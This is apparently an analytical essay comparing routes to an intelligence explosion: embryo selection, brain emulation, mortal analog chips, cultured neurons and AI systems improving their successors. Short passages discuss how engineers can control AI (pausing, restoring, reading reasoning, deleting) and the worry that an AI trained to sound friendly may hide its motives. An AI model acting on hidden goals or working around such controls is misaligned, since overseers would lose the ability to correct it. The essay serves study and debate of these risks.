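Even superhuman researchers would have to wait for cells to grow, patients to recover or equipment to arrive. Suppose a project takes ten years, five spent thinking and five waiting for experiments. If the researchers thought ten times faster, the thinking would take six months, but the waiting would still take five years, so the project would be 45 per cent shorter. Even infinitely fast thinking would shorten it by only 50 per cent.

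Amdahl's law applies here too, with waiting as the part of the work that can't be sped up. The limit depends on the field. If waiting made up 5 per cent of a project, as it might in mathematics, researchers who thought ten times faster would finish nearly seven times as quickly. If waiting made up 90 per cent, as in a long medical trial, they would finish in only 9 per cent less time.

The neurons in enhanced brains would fire no faster than ours, so thinking "ten times faster" would have to mean reaching the same conclusion in a tenth of the time by taking fewer wrong turns. A researcher who takes fewer wrong turns may also run fewer useless experiments, and so spend less time waiting for results.

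| Researchers | Thinking | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Ten times faster | 6 months | 5 years | 5.5 years |
| Infinitely fast | none | 5 years | 5 years |
| Ten times faster, with half the waiting | 6 months | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| Ten times faster, with a tenth of the waiting | 6 months | 6 months | 1 year |

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares use Einstein to show that this is possible. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that he worked out general relativity long before anyone could watch clocks on satellites drift. He had some evidence, but much less than most scientists would have needed.

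The example works well for finding a theory but not for confirming one. Wai and Brown also use Einstein to point out that relativity counts as a scientific advance only because experiments and other evidence later supported it. Physics may also be unusually well suited to this way of working, because a few equations cover many cases. By contrast, nobody could have deduced from a few equations which of 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence.

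Running fewer experiments saves time only if the experiments would have run one after another. If a laboratory runs 20 experiments side by side, each lasting a year, a researcher who needs only one of them still waits a year, although she saves a lot of money. Some delays, such as the years an enhanced child takes to grow up, are not caused by a lack of knowledge.

Enhanced people would therefore speed up work on theory and software a lot, but work on the next generation of brains relatively little.

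### Handing over to machines

Enhanced people who wanted to create better minds could design an AI instead of making those minds out of neurons, and the AI could design its successors. An intelligence explosion could then begin in biology and continue in software.

Suppose that the first enhanced researchers start work after 30 years, as in the favourable case for iterated embryo selection, and that they take another ten years (a guess) to build an AI that designs AI as well as they do. If each successor takes three months to build and is 10 per cent better than the last, a hundredfold improvement takes about 12 more years, or 52 in all. In a purely biological lineage, the second enhanced generation would still be growing up by then. A hand-off to AI requires only one enhanced generation, so most of the doubts about later biological cycles no longer matter.

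Enhanced people might well choose this route. Among the men in SMPY's ablest group, 28 per cent had doctorates in maths, computing, engineering or physical science by age 33. Only 1.8 per cent had one in biology, and 7.8 per cent in medicine or health. These men qualified through their maths scores, so people with other talents might choose differently.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent years on AI safety at MIRI and now works on raising human intelligence, reaches a similar conclusion in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and X-risk is existential risk, such as human extinction.) He divides AI research into "Red" work, which scales up proven ideas in huge training runs, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. Enhanced people would speed up Blue research more, because it depends most on very difficult ideas. Governments would also find Blue research harder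 to control, since it may require only an ordinary computer. Enhanced people would speed up lawmaking less, because it depends more on patient explanation and negotiation, so AI could advance faster than the laws governing it. Benson-Tilsen favours enhancement and wrote the essay to test his own position, so he doesn't endorse every argument in it.

Enhanced people might decide not to build an AI, so the hand-off is not inevitable. In an earlier essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen suggests that more capable researchers would see the danger of a self-improving AI sooner. Today's AI researchers would also find it harder to continue if many people who were plainly more intelligent than them said that nobody should build one. Yet he notes in his later essay that money and status keep drawing people into the field despite years of warnings.

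The enhanced researchers would also have to build self-improving AI before anyone else does. If people with ordinary brains build it in the next 20 years, the enhanced children will still be in school and too young to contribute. The hand-off from enhanced researchers to machines matters only if the problem is too hard for present researchers, or if governments stop them from working on it. How long the machines' part would take is also uncertain, because the need for chips and experiments could slow each cycle of self-improvement.

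### Would smarter people make AI safer?

Some of the strongest supporters of enhancing human intelligence are people who fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. They want enhanced people to solve the alignment problem, which is how to ensure that a powerful AI has goals its makers would endorse.

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable but far beyond present researchers, who can't reliably tell a solution from something that looks like one. They compare these researchers to alchemists who sincerely believed they were close to making gold. Alchemists could survive their mistakes, but a mistake with a superintelligent AI could kill everyone. They think asking an AI for the solution doesn't help much, because an AI capable of finding it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. In their view,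 people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might be able to notice their own rationalisations, so the ideas they expected to work would work.

Benson-Tilsen makes a related argument about problems that allow only one attempt. Someone trying to build a safe AI may not survive the first failure, and so depends much more on theory and foresight than someone trying to build any powerful AI, who can learn from many failures. On this view, extra brainpower helps the people working on safe AI most. This argument is hard to reconcile with his own observation that AI research also depends on difficult ideas and would speed up with everything else. Which effect is larger depends on what the enhanced people choose to work on.

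He also argues that raising everybody's intelligence probably reduces the risk, because lowering it presumably wouldn't, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest one. He says this isn't really a proof. One could reply that lowering intelligence would reduce the risk, because people would take longer to invent dangerous AI. A better argument is that millions of brilliant people curing diseases would weaken the main public justification for building AGI, which is the abundance it might bring.

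### Would the children grow up in time?

The most common objection is that enhanced children would mature too late. In a discussion of Benson-Tilsen's forum post *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026), Riccardo Zucco estimated the wait at 20 to 25 years from birth. Benson-Tilsen answered that 15 to 20 was more likely, since von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20. Some evidence suggests that schooling could be faster. According to Lubinski and Benbow, 12-year-olds in the top 1 in 200 can learn a full high school course in three weeks at a summer programme, and those in the top 1 in 10,000 can learn at least twice as much in that time.

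Even on his figures, biologists would first have to perfect the technology. If that took 15 to 30 years and the children needed another 20 to grow up, the children would start work in 35 to 50 years. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* expects AGI in 5 to 20 years.

Benson-Tilsen accepts part of this objection. In *FAQ*, an essay on whether AGI will come too soon for genetic enhancement to help, he says that enhancement by choosing or editing children's genes is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. But he doesn't think anyone should be more than 80 per cent confident that it will, because current systems get most of their skill from human examples and still learn inefficiently. He then calculates what would be gained if enhanced people ended the danger in 40 years instead of 50. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived already, the chance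 that it arrives in that decade is

$$0.95^{40} - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.05.$$

So speeding up enhancement by ten years would lower the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points. With a 10 per cent chance each year, it would lower the risk by about 1 point.

The arithmetic is right, and reducing extinction risk by even one percentage point is worth a great deal. But if AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, there is an 87 per cent chance that it arrives before year 40, too early for the enhanced people to help. The calculation also assumes that AGI would cause extinction if it arrived before they were ready, and that they would remove the danger completely after that. It supports spending some money on enhancement, but not relying on it.

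Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that it can't run alongside AI development. Governments would first have to shut down the leading AI companies, and a large group of enhanced researchers would then need years or decades to work on alignment. Benson-Tilsen also puts a pause first, and adds that getting enhancement a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. Both positions depend on a political agreement that would have to hold for decades.

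Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project to enhance adults instead if it were on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a project, he expects adult methods to take decades too. Each experiment on an adult brain would take months or years and provide one data point, while geneticists can already learn from the natural variation among billions of people.

### Can anyone align a person?

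Zucco raised the further worry that superintelligent people might be more dangerous than AI because emotion, tribal loyalty and bias influence what they do. He proposed aligning an AI first and then having it develop enhancement safely, the reverse of the order Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. If people did enhance themselves, he wanted them to improve their empathy and judgement along with their intelligence.

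Engineers can also control an AI in ways that parents and teachers mostly can't control a child. They can pause it, restore an earlier version, run copies of it through different tests, read at least some of its reasoning, and retrain or delete it if it behaves badly. No decent society could kill enhanced children because they turned out to be brilliant and ruthless. Each child would also have a different character, so good results with one would not guarantee good results with the next, whereas exact copies of an AI start with the same weights.

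Yudkowsky and Soares reply that enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else. They think the smartest people alive share the basic goodwill of other humans, while an AI trained to sound friendly may have motives that nobody understands. They accept that a power grab is a reasonable fear, and propose starting with visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly and placing them in a well-designed institution.

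This answer is more convincing for modest enhancement than for the distant goal of seven standard deviations. Familiar motives are some reassurance about a person slightly more able than von Neumann, but less about a large population more able than anyone who has ever lived, since many people with ordinary human emotions have done terrible things once they had enough power. The institution would also have to control who used the technology. Benson-Tilsen wants enhancement to be open to everyone, partly because restricting it would cause conflict. That would rule out choosing only altruists, and altruists' children would choose their own goals anyway.

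## Is it silicon that matters, or a mind that can be copied?

People can copy a program running on silicon, speed it up or restore an earlier version, but they can't do any of this with a brain. Silicon and copying nearly always occur together, so ordinary examples can't show which matters for self-improvement. Three unusual cases help separate them: a human mind running on a digital computer, an AI on silicon chips too irregular to copy, and living neurons that play a computer game.

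### Running a human brain as software

Whole brain emulation would turn a particular person's brain into a program. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into recording, mapping and modelling. Scientists first record the living brain's activity, using electrodes or fluorescent markers that light up when a neuron is active. After death, they preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Programmers then write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, link them according to the map, and adjust them until the program's activity matches the recordings.

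Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like the brain for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style well, but they would call it a simulation. If someone asked it about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

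Moving a mind to a computer would not require a theory of intelligence. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson compares it to porting software, or moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who understands the language a program is written in can port it without knowing how the program works. Similarly, scientists who understood single neurons well enough could move a whole mind while knowing little about how it thinks.

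That also limits emulation as a route to superintelligence. A more accurate emulation is no cleverer than the brain it copies, so Chalmers concludes that going beyond the human level would require another method.

In an essay written sixteen years earlier, Hanson suggests why such a method might arrive quickly. Emulations would need no childhood, because their owners could copy the state of a trained mind into a new computer and the copy could start work at once. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who agrees to make a copy whenever the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. He expects that a large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of her. Since the copies would need no training, their number would depend on how fast factories could build computers and on who would pay. If the original were a neuroscientist, her copies could staff a whole field of research.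 But Hanson warns that the copies would lack diversity of thought, which might be a handicap in creative work.

Hanson also expects emulations to run faster than brains. On his assumptions about future computers, an emulation running about 260 times faster than a brain would fit into the head of a body 7 millimetres tall. At that speed, 25 years of growing up and studying would take 35 days, and ten years of thinking would take two weeks. But he suggests that emulations might go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, and one running at this speed would live through 1,000 years in less than four. If that happened, its owners could go back to an earlier copy.

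All of this would produce more research, but from minds no cleverer than ours. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), by Carl Shulman, who had proposed iterated embryo selection a year earlier, describes how emulations might also get better. The simplest method is to save an emulation when she is rested and alert, start a fresh copy from that save for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold, but later generations couldn't repeat the gain. He also suggests a more powerful method, which is to search through thousands or millions of copies, as in Sotala's scenario, and use the best as the template for the next generation. Experimenters could give the copies different educations, or alter the program to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the copy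 impaired or mentally ill.

Enough copies can make up for a very high failure rate. Suppose random alterations lower research ability by 5 per cent on average, and the results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Only about six copies in 1,000 would then be better than the original.

| Copies altered and tested | Average result for the best copy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9% worse than the original |
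| 1,000 | 1.5% better |
| 1,000,000 | 4.7% better |

These numbers are invented. Experimenters would need a test precise enough to tell a real gain of 5 per cent from a lucky score, but they could restore the same copy and retest it as often as they liked. The gain rises slowly with the number of candidates, as it does with embryos, but a round of selection among emulations would take only as long as the test.

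Emulation might therefore lead to an extendible method without being one. Chalmers allows for this, mentioning faster hardware, large clusters of emulations, modified emulations and discoveries that scientists might make by studying simulated brains. He disagrees with Hanson and Shulman mainly about whether to count these as part of emulation or as additions to it.

Shulman's method requires experimenters to delete millions of minds that would behave as if they were human. He thinks it would best suit "superorganisms", families of copies whose members share an aim and are willing to die for it. A society that gave emulations the same rights as other people would have to rule out most of these experiments, so its emulations would improve more slowly.

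Suppose a neuroscientist's emulation improves itself centuries before she can. The two would start with the same arrangement of neurons, so neither intelligence nor the design of the mind could explain the gap. Silicon wouldn't explain it either, because the emulation needs a fast digital computer, whatever engineers build it from. Hanson's calculation assumes nanomechanical computers, which would compute with tiny moving parts instead of transistors.

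### How close is anyone to an emulation?

No existing model comes close to emulating a person. Zanichelli and colleagues scored models of five species on ten measures, and no model did well on all ten. The table shows the state of the field in 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, from about ten worms | A few behaviours, in a simulated body |
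| Zebrafish larva | roughly 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, tracing not finished | How the fish holds its gaze, and how it swims to follow moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete | Activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | about 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | No particular person's brain; simulations of similar size test only whether computers can cope |

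The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Yet *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) reports that scientists have only recently begun to achieve a simulation of its whole brain, imperfectly and for a limited range of behaviours. A researcher interviewed by MIT's McGovern Institute concludes that a wiring diagram doesn't hold enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

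Scientists know more about how far a map can take them from the fruit fly. Philip Shiu and his colleagues published a model of its whole brain in 2024, and Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how simple it is. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. In simplified form, the voltage $v_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

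$$\tau\frac{dv_i}{dt} = -(v_i - v_0) + w\sum_j A_{ij}\,s_j(t).$$

Here $v_0$ is the resting voltage, $\tau$ sets how quickly the neuron returns to it, and $s_j(t)$ is the signal arriving from neuron $j$. $A_{ij}$ is the number of connections from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, with a minus sign if they inhibit it. Shiu's team took every $A_{ij}$ from the map. They gave all the neurons the same resting voltage, threshold and timing, and found the one remaining constant, $w$, by trial and error. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and help start feeding.

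That is impressive for a model with so little fitting. But its connection strengths never change, so the simulated fly can't learn, and a mind that couldn't learn would be no use as a researcher.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu works, showed the model controlling a simulated body that walked, cleaned itself and drank from a bowl. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes a founder's claim that this was the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce several behaviours. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, and only a few neurons carry commands to the body. Two of them control turning, another controls forward speed, and another extends the mouthparts. Separate software turns these commands into coordinated movements, so the simulated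 brain can signal a left turn without controlling each of the six legs. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had released the code for the brain but not for its connection to the body, which was the new part.

Even if we had all the code, lifelike movement would be weak evidence that a simulated brain is faithful to the original. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and two colleagues at the University of Washington connected the neural wiring of a roundworm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically with a worm's brain because the training made up for the brain's errors.

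Mineault has similar doubts about a wave of online demonstrations that appeared in September 2026, after the release of a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, and writes that "we have not uploaded flies." In one, a virtual fly played the rhythm game Beat Saber. The demonstration's creator said that he had overtrained the fly on a single track and that it couldn't play others, so it hardly used what it saw.

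The estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain has fallen sharply. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on emulation, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that experts in 2023 expected a mouse map to take up to 17 years, with 7 to 21 billion dollars for human proofreading alone. He now thinks about five years and 100 million dollars would be enough. Scientists can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so they can see the connections with ordinary light. They can also give each neuron its own colour code, and software can do much of the proofreading. Eon says it will emulate a mouse within two years, which is less time than Schons allows for the map alone. Schons expects the first human emulation "likely in the next few decades".

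A map of a human brain would need more than 2 zettabytes of storage, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives. Recording the brain's activity may be an even bigger problem. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent it in mammals for the foreseeable future. Modellers would therefore have to work out what each human neuron does from its structure and chemistry. They hope to learn how by studying worms, fish and flies, in which they can measure neurons' activity as well as their structure and chemistry.

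An emulated researcher therefore remains hypothetical, but a brain model can already be copied. Anyone can download Shiu's model of the fly brain and run a thousand identical copies, which is impossible with a living fly's brain.

### Silicon that can't pass on what it knows

A digital AI is easy to copy because its weights are numbers and every digital chip does the same arithmetic with them. Making chips this consistent takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton considers what would happen if engineers gave up this consistency. On an analog chip, a weight could be a physical property of a component, such as how easily it conducts electricity. Passing a current through the component would multiply a signal by the weight, using very little power.

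No two components come out of a factory exactly alike, so the settings a chip learns are correct only for that chip. Suppose a component on one chip passes only 90 per cent of the signal it should. During training, the chip learns to compensate by raising the component's weight from 1 to 1.11. If someone copies the 1.11 to a second chip where the same component passes 110 per cent, the result will be 22 per cent too large. Every other weight will be off by a different amount.

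Hinton calls this mortal computation because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A new chip could still learn from an old one, training to give the same outputs until it could replace it. He compares this to education and calls it "a slow and painful process".

Digital copies have a much faster way to share. Thousands of copies of one model can each study different data, and each works out how it would change its weights. If copy $k$ wants to change a weight by $\Delta w_k$, all $N$ copies change it by the average,

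$$\Delta w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Delta w_k.$$

The copies stay identical, and each has learned from what all of them studied. People have to share knowledge through language, which carries far less information. A 20-word sentence might carry 200 bits, while one update to 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, so he believes digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge.

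The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár objects that this advantage depends on how much a network learns from each example. A trillion-bit update is of little use if it contains hardly any knowledge. Suppose a network needs 1,000 examples to learn what a person learns from one. A thousand copies that pooled their updates would then learn only as much as one person. A million copies would learn as much as a person with a thousand times the experience, but only if there were enough fresh data for all of them. The objection therefore reduces the advantage Hinton describes but doesn't remove it, and it matters most in fields where data is scarce.

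Hinton expects models to get much smarter by reasoning from what they already believe, which he thinks could get them round a shortage of data (Fortune, 2026). If a model reaches a conclusion that contradicts another of its beliefs, it has found a mistake and can train on it without new data. A contradiction doesn't show which belief is wrong, so this should work best in subjects like mathematics, where the model can check each step. People and mortal chips can find contradictions too. The only difference is that digital copies could share every correction at once.

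Mortal chips may also be easier to copy than Hinton suggests. A LessWrong user who writes as the gears to ascension (2023) proposed scanning the chip, using another AI to translate the scan into settings for a new one, and then training the new chip to imitate the old one to remove the remaining errors. The copy still wouldn't be exact, because the original had learned to use its own faults, but it might be close enough. Designers could also add wires that expose the signals inside the network, which would give the new chip far more to imitate than the old one's final answers. Or they could transfer the knowledge to a digital computer once and make all further copies from there.

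Teaching also doesn't have to be one to one. A trained chip could answer millions of questions, and a thousand new chips could learn from a recording of its answers. If this took a month, a thousand researchers would be ready a month after the first, instead of on the same day as they would be with direct copying. The delay would matter more if each new chip ended up slightly worse than the one that taught it, but a month is still far shorter than a human childhood.

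Learning might limit mortal chips more. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error. It requires an accurate description of the network, which a mortal chip doesn't have. Hinton says backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

A reader of the LessWrong post asked why anyone would give up copying to save power. The gears to ascension replied that the main saving would come from storing the weights where the chip does its calculations, which doesn't require every chip to be different. If so, engineers could get much of the efficiency and still be able to copy the model. Leading AI models all run on digital chips, and mortal computation, like an emulated person, is mostly useful as a thought experiment. It shows that an AI could run on silicon and still have to teach its successors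 because it couldn't be copied.

### Living neurons that play Pong

Brains are the most familiar mortal computers. Ororbia and Friston (2023) developed Hinton's idea into a research programme that draws on biophysics and cognitive science, and they hope it will guide the design of unconventional computers. Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist, had earlier helped with an experiment that used living neurons to compute.

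Brett Kagan, of the Australian company Cortical Labs, and his colleagues published the experiment in 2022. They grew about 800,000 neurons, some from mouse embryos and some from human stem cells, on chips covered with electrodes, and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrodes in one part of the chip stimulated the neurons in a pattern that depended on the ball's position. A computer read the neurons' activity in other parts and used it to move the paddle up or down.

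Kagan's team needed a way to reward cells that have no desires. They relied on Friston's theory that neurons tend to change in ways that make their inputs more predictable. The neurons got a short, regular burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of random stimulation when it missed. Rallies became longer within about five minutes of play. Cultures that played without this feedback did not improve in the same way.

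The improvement was modest, and the cultures still missed often. The harshest criticism was of the claim in the paper's title that the neurons "exhibit sentience". In 2023 Fuat Balcı and many colleagues replied in the same journal that the results didn't justify talk of sentience or intelligence. Longer rallies are evidence that feedback changed the neurons' activity in a useful direction. They don't show that the neurons had any idea of a ball or a game, since a few lines of code can play Pong perfectly without one.

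Almost everything around the neurons was digital, so scientists can copy the game, the patterns of stimulation and the recordings. They can also copy the cells' DNA, because stem cells keep dividing and can supply any number of new cultures. But they can't copy the state of a culture after it has practised. The electrodes pick up nearby electrical activity but don't measure the strength of each connection. Slicing up the culture to map the connections would kill it, and evidence from the worm suggests that a map wouldn't be enough. Nobody knows how to grow living neurons into a chosen pattern of connections, so even a perfect description wouldn't let scientists recreate the culture.

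A second culture therefore has to learn from the beginning, which takes a few minutes for Pong. If a much larger culture could learn neuroscience, each new one might need an education as long as a student's. A direct link to a computer would let a culture receive data quickly, but it would not let anyone copy what the culture had learned. The same is true of people with brain implants.

Neuron cultures aren't constrained by a skull or a long childhood, and they avoid most of the ethical objections that limit work on brains. A laboratory could edit the genes of stem cells in a thousand different ways, grow a culture from each and repeat the process with whichever learned best, all within months. So living neurons can be edited and tested fairly quickly, even though their knowledge can't be copied. But a gene that improves a culture's performance at Pong might not improve a researcher's brain,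 since a flat layer of cells lacks nearly all of a brain's structure.

### What the comparison leaves

The three cases vary the material and the ease of copying separately.

| Case | Material | Copying what it has learned | What the case isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated person | Any fast digital computer | Exact and quick | What copying and speed would add to a mind of human design |
| AI on a mortal chip | Silicon | Approximate, by imitation or scanning | What an AI would lose without exact copies |
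| Cultured neurons | Living cells and electrodes | Not possible at present | What a link to a computer can't provide |

Silicon is neither necessary nor sufficient for copying a mind. A mind can be copied if people can separate what it has learned from the object that learned it, and digital computers are designed to allow this. Engineers make them from silicon because it works well and they have decades of practice with it.

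Copying alone would not start an intelligence explosion either, as the fly brains show. A million copies of a model that can't learn will never produce a better one. Sotala warned that even a million emulated neuroscientists might understand their own minds no better than neuroscientists do now. In that case, they would have to find improvements largely by trial and error.

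## Can an AI system modify itself more easily than a brain can?

Engineers can copy an AI system exactly, but copying leads to better minds only if someone can change a copy and find out whether the change helped. This may be harder with today's leading AI systems than with ordinary software, which programmers rewrite every day, because nobody wrote or fully understands the parts that make these systems intelligent.

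### Readable code and unreadable weights

Early writers on self-improvement pictured an AI that reads its own source code, finds a weak part and rewrites it. Yudkowsky called such a system a seed AI. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea its strictest form in the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that does the rewriting, but only after proving mathematically that the change helps. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out that people who build self-modifying systems today have given up on such proofs and instead let the system make a change, then test whether it helped.

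A large language model, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, has little source code to read. What it has learned is stored in numbers called weights, and a fairly short program tells the computer how to combine them. Anyone who has the file can read each weight exactly, but that reveals very little, because a weight's effect depends on the other weights. For example, a signal that passes through two connections in a row, with weights of 2 and 3, comes out six times as strong, as it would with weights of 1 and 6. A model may have 100 billion weights, so an AI that could take in a million at a time would need 100,000 readings to see them all, and that still wouldn't tell it what they do.

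Changing the weights is much easier than understanding them. For each weight $w$, training works out how much a slight increase would raise the model's error $L$, and then moves the weight slightly the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \epsilon\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small step size. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.02, the slope is 2, and a step size of 0.001 lowers the weight by 0.002. Training does this to every weight at once, over and over, and nobody has to know what any of them does. The drawback is that engineers can't easily make one particular change, such as correcting a single bad habit of reasoning while leaving everything else alone.

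AI agents, models that can use tools and carry out long tasks, also have a readable part. Their "scaffolding" is ordinary code that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 system called Gödel Agent that rewrites its own scaffolding, much as a seed AI was supposed to rewrite itself. But it can't rewrite the model that the scaffolding runs, which provides most of its ability.

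So far, most systems that improve themselves without outside help have soon stopped improving. With a method called Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answers, but the gains level off after a few rounds. Other researchers found that models without outside feedback can't reliably correct their own reasoning, and that their revised answers are often worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that systems still depend on tests that people designed. This is less of a handicap in programming than in most subjects, because a computer can run code and check whether it works.

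### The DNA objection

An AI that can read its own code might be no more able to make itself smarter than a person who can read their own DNA sequence. *The first AI probably won’t be very smart*, a post on LessWrong, notes that anyone can buy their own sequence for a few thousand dollars. Nobody has used one to start an intelligence explosion, and according to the post, the idea seems laughable.

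One commenter replied that DNA is "really bad source code" that biologists find almost unreadable, while code that people have written is far easier to follow. That would be a good argument for a seed AI's advantage over a brain, but it doesn't apply to a neural network, whose weights are also close to unreadable.

Another commenter thought that write access matters more than read access, and added that DNA is the code for "the robot that builds your brain", not the brain's source code. In a neural network, the training program is like the genome, since it is a short set of instructions for building something much more complicated, and the finished weights are like the connections between neurons. Engineers can change the training program and run it again, which takes about three months for a leading model and far less for a small one. They can also adjust the finished weights directly, whereas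 doctors have no way to set billions of connections in an adult brain to chosen strengths.

The strongest reply concerns what the first commenter called the debugging cycle, the time it takes to find out whether a fix works. It would take years to learn whether altering a few letters of DNA had produced a cleverer person. Engineers can save a neural network's weights, train it a little more, test it, and restore the saved weights if it has got worse. For a small change, this might take a few hours.

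A laboratory that can test changes this quickly can improve a model without understanding why the changes work. Suppose each trial takes six hours and only one in 100 succeeds, improving the model by 0.5 per cent. Running one trial at a time, the laboratory would complete 1,460 in a year and keep about 15 of the changes, making the model between 7 and 8 per cent better. If biologists altered an embryo on the day the trials began, the resulting baby would be about three months old at the end of that year.

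The tests catch only the faults they are designed to detect. Extra training that improves a model's programming might damage some other ability, and engineers won't know to restore the saved file unless they notice the damage. Some improvements also require more than small adjustments. A new architecture usually means training a model from scratch, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Even so, the DNA objection shows only that reading a mind's description isn't enough to improve it. Current AI systems have very little of the self-knowledge that the objection requires, yet engineers keep improving them.

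### Improving a successor

An AI doesn't have to change its own weights to take part in an intelligence explosion. In Good's argument and Chalmers's, one designer builds a better designer, and the first can stay exactly as it was. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an early form of this process in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In outline, it has four steps:

1. People choose a goal, such as making training faster.
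2. AI agents write the code for experiments, run them and report what happened.
3. People decide which results to trust and use. Agents write much of the code for training the next model.
4. The company trains and tests the new model, then puts it to work on the second step.

This loop is recursive if each new model does the second and third steps better than the last and so helps produce an even better successor. The older model never edits itself, and neither model needs to understand its own weights.

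Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, and says no system can do this yet. In the wider sense, a process that includes people can also count.

In one experiment, Anthropic's agents did nearly all of the second step without help. The problem was whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The weak supervisor's own score set a floor, and the strong model's score after training on correct answers set a ceiling. Each method then got a mark for how much of the gap it closed:

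$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. A team of agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about 18,000 dollars of computing. The agents thought of the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. But people had chosen a problem with a clear score, which suits trial and error, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

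Claude also helps keep training running. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would normally have taken two or three days.

Successors can also turn out worse. Zhang and colleagues discuss model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on text from earlier generations and gradually loses the variety of the original human writing. Any loop that relies on models for its training data runs this risk. It matters less when models mainly contribute code and experiments, because people can test those before using them.

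### Is there an introspection threshold?

Zhang and colleagues doubt that AI systems can keep improving without people unless they can examine themselves. They start from a puzzle that the mathematician John von Neumann took up in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have produced descendants more complex than their ancestors. Von Neumann thought that machines below a critical level of complexity would build simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves.

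His solution was a machine with three parts. A constructor, $A$, builds whatever a blueprint describes. A copier, $B$, duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller, $C$, runs the other two in the right order. The machine carries a blueprint of $A + B + C$. It follows the blueprint to build a new machine, then attaches a copy of the blueprint so that the new machine can reproduce too. Because the machine copies the blueprint as well as following it, the blueprint doesn't need to contain a description of itself.

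The proposed equivalent for AI is introspection, which Zhang and colleagues define as the ability to simulate one's own operations well enough to find faults and correct them. They mean a computational ability and make no claim about consciousness. The mathematics comes from Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. Let $f$ be any procedure that takes one program and always returns another. Kleene proved that there is a program $e$ which behaves exactly as $f(e)$ does:

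$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}.$$

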